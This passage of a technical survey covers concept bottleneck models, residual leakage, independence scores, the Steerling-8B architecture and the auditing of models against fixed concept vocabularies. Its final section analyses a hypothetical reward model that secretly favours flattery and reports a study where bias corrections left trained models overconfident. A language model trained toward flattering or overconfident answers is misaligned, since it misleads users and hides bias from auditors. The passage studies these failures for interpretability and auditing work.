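In bottleneck mode, a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input replaces $p(z \mid x)$. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes predict the same class:

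$$\text{SIS} = \Pr(y_x = \bar{y}_x)$$

where $y_x$ is the default prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ is the bottleneck prediction. Suppose a review praises the staff but complains about a long wait, and only the residual carries the wait. Default mode might predict two stars, while bottleneck mode, which fills in an average wait, predicts four. If the prediction changes for 40% of reviews, the score is 60%.

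The score from a test set is only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it is likely to be from the true value, given $n$ independent test inputs:

$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\text{SIS}} - \text{SIS}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Debot and Marra give the example of a 60% score on 1,000 inputs, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/2000} \approx 0.043$, so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would take about 4,600 inputs, which is often feasible because the score needs no labels.

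A high score means little if one class dominates. If a model labels 90% of reviews positive in default mode and all of them positive in bottleneck mode, its score is 90%, even though the concepts don't affect the labels. Debot and Marra use a modified score for one of their two tasks because its classes are so unbalanced.

### Penalising reliance on the residual

The same comparison can serve as a training penalty. Debot and Marra train the model to maximise

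$$\sum \Big[\log p(y \mid c, x) + \alpha \log p(c \mid x) - \beta\, D\big(p(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p(\bar{y} \mid c, x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two modes' predictions are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested five designs with residual pathways on two image tasks. All of them passed on their concepts as yes/no values, which leaves little room for information to leak through the concept scores.

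On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive from other facial attributes, which don't fully determine the answers. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores. The penalty raised the scores, and developers could choose how much accuracy to give up.

The other task, MNIST-Addition, is to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identify both digits, so the residual is unnecessary. Yet models trained only for accuracy relied on it heavily, even when their final layers were flexible enough to compute the sum from the concepts. When trained with the penalty, the flexible models were highly accurate without the residual.

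Several models with simpler final layers couldn't do this. They were either very accurate and fully dependent on the residual, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain why using the example of exclusive or, which no weighted sum of two concepts can compute. A residual can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which a linear layer can then add. So heavy use of a residual doesn't prove that a concept is missing, since the residual may hold combinations of concepts already on the list.

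The penalty can have very little effect on accuracy. On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained with it reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate one trained without it. Debot and Marra also compared the ten largest weights that each model used to predict "young". Many belonged to unnamed residual units in the model trained without the penalty, whereas the large weights in the other model belonged to named concepts such as grey hair.

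Those weights are easier to read, but they can still include credit for omitted concepts. In the restaurant example, suppose that the task loss and $D$ both use squared differences and that the residual is flexible. For any $\beta$ above zero, the best model is then

$$1.1 \times \text{service} + \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,(\text{waiting time} - 0.6 \times \text{service})$$

The weight on service is 1.1, as in a regression that leaves out waiting time. With $\beta = 1$, the whole expression simplifies to 0.8 × service + 0.5 × waiting time, so rewriting a review to improve the service by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.8. With a larger $\beta$, that effect gets closer to 1.1. The penalty makes the explanation more accurate by changing the model to fit it. This helps someone building a new model but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

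Other ways to increase a model's use of its concepts had smaller effects. Randomly dropping the residual during training raised the independence score only as far as was possible without reducing accuracy. Training the concept part of the model to predict the label by itself, with the residual added separately, raised the score only slightly.

### Why the score can disagree with completeness

Completeness depends on how much information the concepts contain, whereas the independence score depends on how the model uses them. Four versions of the restaurant model from the previous section show the difference. All four score a review as 0.5 × service + 1.0 × waiting time, but they divide that score differently between the weight on service and the residual. Suppose a positive score means a positive label, both concepts are normally distributed, and bottleneck mode replaces the residual with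 its average, which is zero.

| Residual | Weight on service | Independence score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time − 0.6 × service | 1.1 | 80% |
| Waiting time | 0.5 | 80% |
| Waiting time + 0.5 × service | 0.0 | 50% |
| Waiting time + 0.8 × service | −0.3 | 20% |

The accuracy-based completeness score for service is 0.60 in every row, because service is equally informative about the label each time. The version that Havasi and colleagues use also stays constant, because it fills in the residual that usually accompanies each level of service. Bottleneck mode fills in the same residual for every review, so it discards any information about service that the residual holds.

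Debot and Marra describe an extreme case in which the concepts contain everything relevant to the task but the final layer gives all its weight to a single residual unit. Completeness is 1, yet the displayed concept weights are all zero. Conversely, a strict bottleneck with a concept for service but none for waiting time has an independence score of 100% because it has no residual, even though its vocabulary is incomplete.

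The first two rows also show a limit of the independence score. Both models score 80%, although one gives service the correct weight and the other more than doubles it.

Debot and Marra argue that making the residual independent of the concepts is neither necessary nor sufficient. A residual with no information about service can still determine most predictions if the wait matters more than service. A residual that duplicates service does no harm if the final layer doesn't use it.

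### The case against leakage

A residual pathway is a declared form of leakage, and researchers disagree about whether a model that leaks can still explain its predictions. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) argues that when a concept score contains extra information, we can no longer read it as the probability that the concept is present.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each concept's representation for predicting that concept but doesn't penalize it for carrying other information. In the worst case, the "service" representation could contain the entire review. They propose a penalty that pulls each representation towards a fixed value for each value of its concept, such as 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". Two reviews that report good service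 would then have nearly the same service score, whatever else they describe.

To measure leakage, they deliberately left some known factors out of the vocabulary. If $N$ is an omitted factor, $C$ the true concept values and $Z$ the model's concept representations, their measure is

$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the omitted factor that the representations remove beyond what the true concept values reveal. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty.

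| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic Shapes3D images, nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's success came from information outside its vocabulary. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because the model was never supposed to have that information. But on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty removed very little of this leakage, and they acknowledge that removing all of it from such varied images is still difficult.

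Their measure may also miss some leakage. The task on Shapes3D was to name the object's shape, which the concepts predicted poorly. With a weak penalty, leakage about the omitted factors fell to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%. The representations may have leaked the shape itself, which the measure doesn't count because shape is the label, not an omitted factor.

Leakage can interfere with concept interventions too. When Almudévar and colleagues corrected several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck, its errors sometimes increased. Overwriting a concept's representation also overwrites whatever else the model stored there. The results on the animal photographs support this explanation, since little information leaked there and all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

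A residual that stays in place during corrections can cause a different problem. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added speckled noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. A person can often still recognise a wing colour or a set of stripes in a noisy photograph, so correcting the concepts should fix the prediction. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they corrected every concept.

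| Model | Clean images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 90.6% | 75.3% |

Once someone has set every concept in the standard bottleneck, nothing from the image reaches the final layer, so noise in the image doesn't affect the prediction. In the concept embedding model, each concept's vector still depends on the image. Noise pushes those vectors outside their training range, and setting the concepts correctly can't bring them back. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the extra information raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on clean images and lowered it by 14 on noisy ones.

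Their alternative, MixCEM, uses leaked information only when the model is confident about a concept. Each concept has a fixed vector $\bar{c}$ and a residual $r(x)$ that depends on the input, which the model combines as

$$\bar{c} + \big(1 - H(\hat{p})\big)\,r(x)$$

where $H(\hat{p})$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. If the predicted probability is 0.5, the residual disappears. If it is 0.9, the model keeps 53% of the residual. Noisy images usually make concept predictions less certain, so they let less of the residual through. Training also drops residuals at random and rewards the model for predicting well from the fixed vectors alone.

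MixCEM was 74.5% accurate on clean bird photographs with a quarter of the concepts, about the same as a concept embedding model. A standard bottleneck was 56.5% accurate. On noisy animal photographs with an incomplete vocabulary, MixCEM with corrections was up to about 48% more accurate than the embedding model. It doesn't always recover its full accuracy under noise, though, and may fail if the noise is so bad that a person can't identify the correct concepts.

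### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, the lead author of the leakage-poisoning study, also makes the most detailed argument for allowing leakage. The argument is that vocabularies usually lack some of the concepts a task needs, and a model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary has to be less accurate than one that isn't. The restricted model's explanations are partial too, so banning leakage lowers accuracy without making the vocabulary complete.

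Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, meaning that the residual $R$ holds all the information about the label $Y$ that the concepts $C$ lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

The second is localisation, meaning that each concept's useful information is in the part of the representation that a correction changes. Otherwise the residual could also contain information about "service", which would still affect the prediction after someone corrected the service score.

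To encourage both sufficiency and localisation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for errors the model makes when every concept has its true value, much like the intervention loss of Marcou and colleagues. Under some assumptions, minimising this loss provably achieves sufficiency. There's no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

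The main test used 22 bird concepts and a hybrid bottleneck with 500 extra unnamed units. Corrections had hardly affected this design in the past. The baseline was an independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little.

| Measure | Hybrid with the new loss | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept ranking score (chance is 0.5) | 0.937 | 0.939 |

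The hybrid also became more accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts. On four other image datasets, designs that keep the leaked information during corrections gave similar results. Designs that overwrite it could start out more accurate than the baseline but became less accurate with each correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models relied on the same concepts. For each species, the hybrid's five largest weights matched an average of 4.31 of the independent bottleneck's five largest. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts matched on 4.45. Without the new loss, the hybrid matched on only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the model without leakage doesn't score better on common measures of interpretability.

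This is good evidence that the new loss made the hybrid give more weight to its named concepts, but it doesn't show how much they explain. Five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect, and they may account for the hybrid's accuracy advantage of 25.7 percentage points over the independent bottleneck. If switching off the residual left the hybrid about as accurate as that bottleneck, at least 25.7% of its predictions would change, so its independence score could be no higher than about 74%.

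The independent bottleneck is also a questionable standard for judging which weights are right. It learns from an incomplete vocabulary, so its weights include credit for omitted concepts, like the 1.1 for service in the restaurant example. A hybrid that matched those weights would have the same misattribution, along with a residual that offsets part of it.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage under distribution shift is a legitimate safety concern. The two sides also agree that removing leakage from a model with an incomplete vocabulary reduces its accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues even propose adding an extra variable to carry the missing information, so that the concept scores can stay free of leakage. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how useful a partial explanation is, which for an auditor depends on what the residual contributes to the predictions.

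### Do effective corrections show that the explanation is right?

Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to corrections as an operational test of whether it uses its concepts properly. If correcting a concept improves predictions, the concept has some influence on the output, but the model may still give it the wrong weight.

Suppose one of the four restaurant models underestimates the service in a review by one standard deviation. This error affects both the service score and any trace of service in the residual. Someone then corrects the service score but leaves the residual unchanged. The table shows how far the model's output is from the correct score. In the last column, the model has also rated the wait 0.6 standard deviations worse than it was, as the correlation between wait and service would suggest.

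| Weight on service | Error if it read the wait correctly | Error if it also misread the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Any, before correction | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.4 |

The correction works perfectly with the true weight of 0.5 if the model predicted the wait correctly. If the model got both service and the wait wrong, the correction works perfectly with the wrong weight of 1.1, because the extra weight on service offsets the error about the wait. Training on corrected concepts favours whichever weight makes corrections work best, so it could favour the wrong one.

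The test rules out some explanations. In the middle column, a correction reduces the error only if the weight is between 0 and 1.0, and in the last column only if it is between 0 and 2.2. So a correction that reduces the error is evidence that the weight has the right sign and isn't far too large.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that corrections can work well even when a network's units don't track concepts reliably. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without teaching it to predict concepts, but overwrote 22 of its internal units with the true concept values during training and penalised the resulting errors. The finished network responded well to corrections. Without them, those units tracked their concepts with an average ranking score of only 0.81, well below the hybrid's 0.94. Someone who read the units as an explanation would often be misled about which concepts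 were present.

Debot and Marra also point out that a model using its concepts heavily can respond strongly to corrections while its residual still carries a lot of task-relevant information.

Low leakage doesn't establish that an explanation is right. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in the concept predictions of an energy-based bottleneck, a design that scores how well concepts and labels fit together. Leakage, measured as the extra information the concept predictions held about the label, was only 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. It was low because the model predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation of the same kind of model and found that, on two of their five datasets, it contained more information about omitted factors than an ordinary network's.

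A better test compares a concept intervention with a counterfactual edit that makes the same change. The edit changes the output by 0.5 in all four restaurant models, while the intervention changes it by the weight on service, so the two agree only when that weight is correct. The edit must change only the service, but nobody needs to know what the residual contains.

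## How do language models built on concepts deal with the gap?

Some text classifiers have a residual only during training, to determine when their concept vocabulary is large enough. Steerling-8B, a text-generating language model with more than 33,000 named concepts, keeps its residual permanently.

### Adding concepts until the residual stops helping

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, present CT-CBM, a method that turns an existing text classifier such as BERT into a concept bottleneck:

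1. A small language model lists the topics in each text. An algorithm groups similar topics into candidate concepts, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both come under "supernatural entities".
2. Each candidate gets a score, which is the product of two numbers. One measures how much the concept's direction in BERT's activations matters to BERT's output. The other measures how well a simple linear rule can detect the concept from those activations.
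3. The starting vocabulary is a small set of high-scoring concepts, chosen so that at least 99% of the training texts contain one or more of them.
4. The method trains two bottlenecks. The plain version predicts the class from the concept scores alone, and the other version adds a residual, computed directly from BERT's activations.
5. If the plain version reaches at least 95% of the other version's accuracy, the vocabulary counts as complete and the method deletes the residual. Otherwise it adds more concepts and returns to step 4.

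This test is a completeness score in which the version with a residual takes the place of the original predictor.

Bhan and colleagues compared CT-CBM with two other methods, C3M and CB-LLM. Tan and colleagues used C3M on the restaurant reviews. In CB-LLM, ChatGPT proposes concepts, and the method scores each one by how similar it is to the text. The table gives results for BERT. Concept detection is an F1 score, which is 100 when a model flags a concept in exactly the texts that contain it.

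| Texts | BERT's accuracy | CT-CBM's accuracy | Concepts used | Detection, CT-CBM | Detection, C3M | Detection, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 of 41 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 56.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 of 63 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 56.0 |
| Legal provisions | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 of 78 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 47.7 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 of 57 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
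| Film synopses | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 of 68 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 29.8 |

The competing methods used every candidate concept and were about as accurate as CT-CBM. CT-CBM's short lists are much easier to read, but it leads in detection partly because it favours concepts that are easy to detect. If BERT relied on a concept that a linear rule detects poorly, CT-CBM would tend to leave it out.

On medical abstracts, CT-CBM stopped at 15 concepts despite losing six percentage points of accuracy. Its stopping test can miss such a loss because it compares the two bottlenecks with each other and not with BERT, so any accuracy that both lose doesn't affect the result.

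A control experiment raises a more serious doubt. Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers and ran the method ten times. Average accuracy was 90.5% on AG News (90.6% with the full method), 99.5% on DBpedia (also 99.5%) and 91.7% on film synopses (92.7%), with about the same number of concepts. A vocabulary can therefore evidently pass the test without containing the concepts that matter most to BERT, although the real scores did improve concept detection substantially on DBpedia and the synopses.

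A model can also be accurate when its concept scores don't track their concepts well. When CT-CBM used its own candidate concepts instead of C3M's, its detection score on AG News was only 52.1, but its accuracy was 91.1%, slightly higher than with C3M's. Leakage could explain this. A linear classifier needs only three directions in BERT's activations to separate AG News's four classes, and twelve continuous scores trained jointly with the task can carry that information whatever concepts they are named after.

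One of Bhan and colleagues' illustrations looks like misattribution. They changed "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a news story, and the predicted class changed from business to science and technology. The bottleneck's explanation was a shift from "Financial terms" to "Security and identification methods", although nothing in the edit concerns security. The vocabulary may have had no closer concept for computing.

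*AnyBottle* (2026) also adds one concept per round, but chooses it by comparing the bottleneck with a black-box model trained on the same activations. It looks at the inputs where the two disagree and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's failures there. This selects concepts for agreement with the black-box model instead of accuracy alone. On six image datasets and two text datasets, it used fewer concepts than other methods that need no concept labels and stayed close to the black-box model's performance. Its candidate concepts can come from a sparse autoencoder, in which case someone still has to work out what each one means.

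### Steerling-8B's hidden state

A classifier with four classes may need only 12 concepts, but a model that writes about any subject needs far more. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters developed by Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in its most confident predictions first, rather than writing from left to right.

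Steerling-8B's vocabulary of 33,732 named concepts comes from 6.6 million documents, including web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The documents were split into 44 million short passages, or chunks, a language model tagged each chunk, and about 500 million tags were grouped into the concepts. Most of the concepts describe what a passage is about. The model also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, three times as many, which it learns without labels.

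For each position in the text, the network computes a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes this straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts and adds them up:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$. The unnamed concepts work the same way, with directions $U_j$ and activations $u_j$. The residual is whatever remains:

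$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The output layer is linear, so the logit for any word $y$ (its score before conversion to a probability) splits exactly into three terms:

$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + e_y$$

$W_y$ holds the output weights for that word. The named concepts contribute $a_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k}$, the unnamed ones contribute $b_y = W_y \cdot \hat{u}$, and the residual contributes $e_y = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$. The named term is the sum of each named concept's contribution, $k_i\,(W_y \cdot K_i)$.

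Madsen and colleagues write that this design "forces every prediction to pass through an additive concept representation". But substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

The output layer receives the same input it would receive without any concepts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out the computation step by step and shows the same sequence, in which the model removes the concept information to get the residual and then adds it back. If someone replaced all 33,732 directions with random ones at this last stage, the residual would change to compensate and every logit would stay the same.

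So the architecture alone doesn't make the model use its concepts. That pressure has to come from training.

### How training pushes information into the concepts

Part of the pressure on the model to rely on its concepts comes from residual dropout, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. CREAM uses the same technique on its side channel.

Three extra losses determine what goes where. The concept loss trains the named activations to match the labels. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model combines the activations at different positions $t$ into one probability for the chunk:

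$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t}(1 - k_{c,t})$$

A high activation at a single position is enough to satisfy this loss.

The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to supply everything that the correct named concepts don't:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|\hat{u}_t - (h_t - \hat{k}_t^{\text{GT}})\big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of blanked-out positions, and $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the named part computed from the true labels. If the named activations were also correct, a loss of zero would leave no residual. In practice the unnamed concepts can't bring the loss to zero, because Madsen and colleagues saved memory by building all 101,196 directions from 256 basic ones. The unnamed part can therefore vary in at most 256 dimensions, while the hidden state has 4,096.

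The independence loss penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}\big\|\Psi^\top \Phi\big\|_F^2$$

The matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain the named and unnamed parts at each position, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is 4,096. The squared norm sums all the squared covariances between the two parts, so the loss is zero when they are linearly uncorrelated.

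This loss has a precursor in concept bottleneck generative models, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024 and extended to protein language models in 2025. In a protein model, the named concepts are biological properties, and an unnamed channel carries the other information needed to write a sequence. An orthogonality loss pushes the two representations to be at right angles, but representations at right angles can still be correlated. For example, the directions for service and waiting time could be at right angles while their activations rose and fell together from review to review. The independence loss would penalise this correlation, but the orthogonality loss wouldn't.

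Early in training, the model often receives the named part computed from the true labels instead of from its own prediction, a technique called teacher forcing. This limits leakage, since true labels can't carry hidden extra information. Madsen and colleagues gradually reduced teacher forcing because the finished model has no true labels when it writes text.

### What does a concept contribution of 0.876 count?

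Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction goes through the concepts by comparing the sizes of the three terms in a logit. They call the resulting ratio concept contribution:

$$\frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |e_y|}$$

After the second of three training stages, the average was 0.876. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the results tables don't separate the two. The named concepts' share could in principle be anything from zero to 0.876.

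One experiment suggests that the unnamed concepts supply much of it. On a smaller model, compressing only the unnamed directions lowered the ratio from about 0.90 to 0.80, and some of what those directions had carried moved to the residual.

The ratio can also understate the residual, because it ignores signs. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a word's logit, the unnamed concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1. The concept contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, almost exactly the reported average. But the logit is 2, and deleting the residual would halve it. The ratio would also rise if the named concepts raised every word's logit by the same amount, even though the model's predictions wouldn't change.

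Debot and Marra's independence score would be more informative, provided that the auditor replaced both the unnamed part and the residual with their averages.

Steerling-8B has a residual because removing it hurt performance too much. Madsen and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without a residual. The model without one had a clearly higher prediction error throughout. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, compared with 36% for the model with one and 25% for guessing. Its concept contribution was 1.0, but only because all its information had to pass through the concepts.

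It's unclear whether larger models would rely less on the residual. Across small models of increasing size, concept contribution rose with computing power. A curve based on computing power alone levels off at 1.0, which would mean the residual eventually vanishes. A second curve, which treats model size and amount of text separately, fits the data much better and levels off at 0.864. On that estimate, the residual would still contribute about 14% of the total however large the model became.

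### What went wrong in pretraining, and what changed

Steerling-8B was pretrained on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The named and unnamed parts stayed well separated for most of the run, but the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues blame two schedules that made training harder at the same time. The share of blanked-out text had risen towards 80%, which left the model little context, and teacher forcing had decreased, so the output layer depended more on predicted concepts. The problem hadn't appeared in their small-scale tests.

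The model also responded poorly to steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model writes. In a test of 72 random concepts, a second language model rated each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
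| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the pretrained model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but quality dropped considerably. Roughly a third of concepts did not become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had never exposed the model to injected directions, so it had not learned to respond to them.

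They addressed both problems in mid-training, a further run on 150 billion tokens:

- The share of blanked-out text varied uniformly instead of drifting upwards.
- Teacher forcing fell to zero, so the output layer learned to work with the model's own concept predictions.
- A second independence term penalised overlap between the named part and the residual.
- Residual dropout rose to 30%, and each prediction could use at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.
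- In four short phases, they injected concept directions and trained the model to activate the concept and produce words typical of it.

Steering improved, though its combined score only roughly matched that of prompting the pretrained model. Madsen and colleagues directly trained the model to respond to steering, so the improvement shows that the model can follow an injected concept, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on that concept when nobody injects it.

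The next table follows the interpretability measures through a third stage, in which they trained the model to follow instructions.

| Measure | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Match between concept names and typical words (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
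| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Mid-training cut the independence loss by 19%, but instruction training then nearly doubled it. The version that answers users' questions therefore has more overlap between its named and unnamed parts than the pretrained version. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the concepts in an answer may differ a lot from those in the question, which makes them harder to predict, but they haven't confirmed this.

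The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts accurately, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk contained ten of them, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 10 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0027. The match between names and typical words is more encouraging, since no loss in pretraining rewarded it directly.

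### What does an exact split of a logit establish?

An exact split avoids one weakness of a surrogate, which only approximates the predictor it explains. If a named concept contributes 0.8 to a word's logit, removing that term at the output layer, with everything else fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 0.8. The residual has to stay fixed too, because it is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. If the software recalculated it after the edit, its contribution to the logit would rise by 0.8 and cancel the change.

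But many splits of the same logit are exact. Suppose Steerling-8B's logit for the word "excellent" followed the restaurant formula, 0.5 × service + 1.0 × waiting time, with the usual correlation of 0.6, and that only service had a name. The table shows three ways to divide the logit, with the two losses for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats the logit as the whole hidden state and, for the independence loss, gives the covariance before squaring.

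| Named part | Unnamed part | Residual | Reconstruction loss | Covariance, named and unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × service | Waiting time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 × service | Waiting time − 0.6 × service | 0.6 × service | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1.1 × service | Waiting time − 0.6 × service | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows add up to the same logit for every text. The top row gives service the correct weight, but the independence loss penalises it because service and waiting time are correlated. The middle row keeps the correct weight by putting the shared information in the residual, but Mid-training's second independence term penalises that too. The bottom row satisfies both losses but more than doubles the credit for service, as would any residual uncorrelated with the named concepts.

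Madsen and colleagues argue that linear independence is the property concept attribution needs, because overlapping information would inflate one part's credit at the other's expense. The example shows that removing the overlap moves the shared information to the named concepts without settling which part should get credit for it.

How far this happens in Steerling-8B is unknown. In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unnamed concepts, so they don't set the named weights directly. Those weights matter to the prediction when dropout removes the residual. If the unnamed part has already converged to waiting time − 0.6 × service, the best weight for service is then 1.1. But the independence loss never reached zero, so the model probably lies somewhere between these cases, and its exact logits can't show where.

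The division among named concepts is also uncertain. With 33,732 directions in 4,096 dimensions, many combinations of activations could produce the same named part. The concept labels narrow these down, but they apply to whole chunks, so they only loosely determine which words a concept gets credit for.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept's contribution can be exact even when the concept's name is incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the concept's activation, but a reader who sees "sports" at the top of the list could not tell that gender was part of the reason.

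## What can a fixed vocabulary tell an auditor about objectives nobody anticipated?

An auditor can test a model for any objective that someone has thought to list. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model favours long answers can add length to the vocabulary and test it with edits. A clean result is evidence about length, but not about any objective missing from the list. An unlisted objective may even appear in the explanation as reliance on a listed concept that seems harmless.

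*Position* (2025), a defence of sparse autoencoders, separates tasks in which researchers already know the concepts from tasks in which they have to discover them. One of its examples of discovery is auditing a model for unknown concepts that bias its outputs. A fixed vocabulary can't be used for that kind of audit, because someone has to choose its concepts before the audit starts.

### A reward model that favours flattery

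A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train the language model to get higher scores. Suppose an auditor explains one with three concepts: accuracy, politeness and detail. Nobody has noticed that it also favours flattery. With every concept on a standard scale, its true formula is

$$\text{reward} = 1.0 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.3 \times \text{detail} + 0.5 \times \text{flattery}$$

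Flattery correlates with politeness at 0.6, and no other pair of concepts correlates. By the omitted-variable formula, the surrogate will be

$$1.0 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.3 \times \text{detail} + 0.3 \times \text{politeness}$$

It explains 88% of the variance in the reward. The reward model ignores politeness, but an auditor would probably be content with this result, since it describes a model that mainly rewards accuracy and gives a little extra for detail and politeness.

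Acting on the explanation could make the reward worse. Suppose the developer decides that politeness shouldn't count and subtracts 0.3 × politeness from the reward. On the same data, a new surrogate gives politeness a weight of zero, so the correction appears to have worked. But the reward still adds 0.5 for flattery, and it now subtracts 0.3 for politeness. Training a language model on the corrected reward would favor responses that are flattering and rude.

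Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analyse corrections of this kind in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They prove that subtracting a feature's estimated contribution always brings that feature's weight to zero on the audit data and leaves the other listed weights unchanged. They also prove that no score computed on the audit data can show whether a bias has disappeared or moved to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only after training, when the language model produces responses unlike those in the audit.

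Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a leading reward model with an added penalty for length. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend tracking several features of trained models' responses. That's good advice, but it requires another list of features. If the pressure moves to a feature nobody tracks, the developer may see quality fall without knowing why.

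Current correction methods often start from a fixed list of attributes. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, presents a method that sets how strongly to correct a reward model for each new dataset, but it selects from predefined attributes such as length and confidence.

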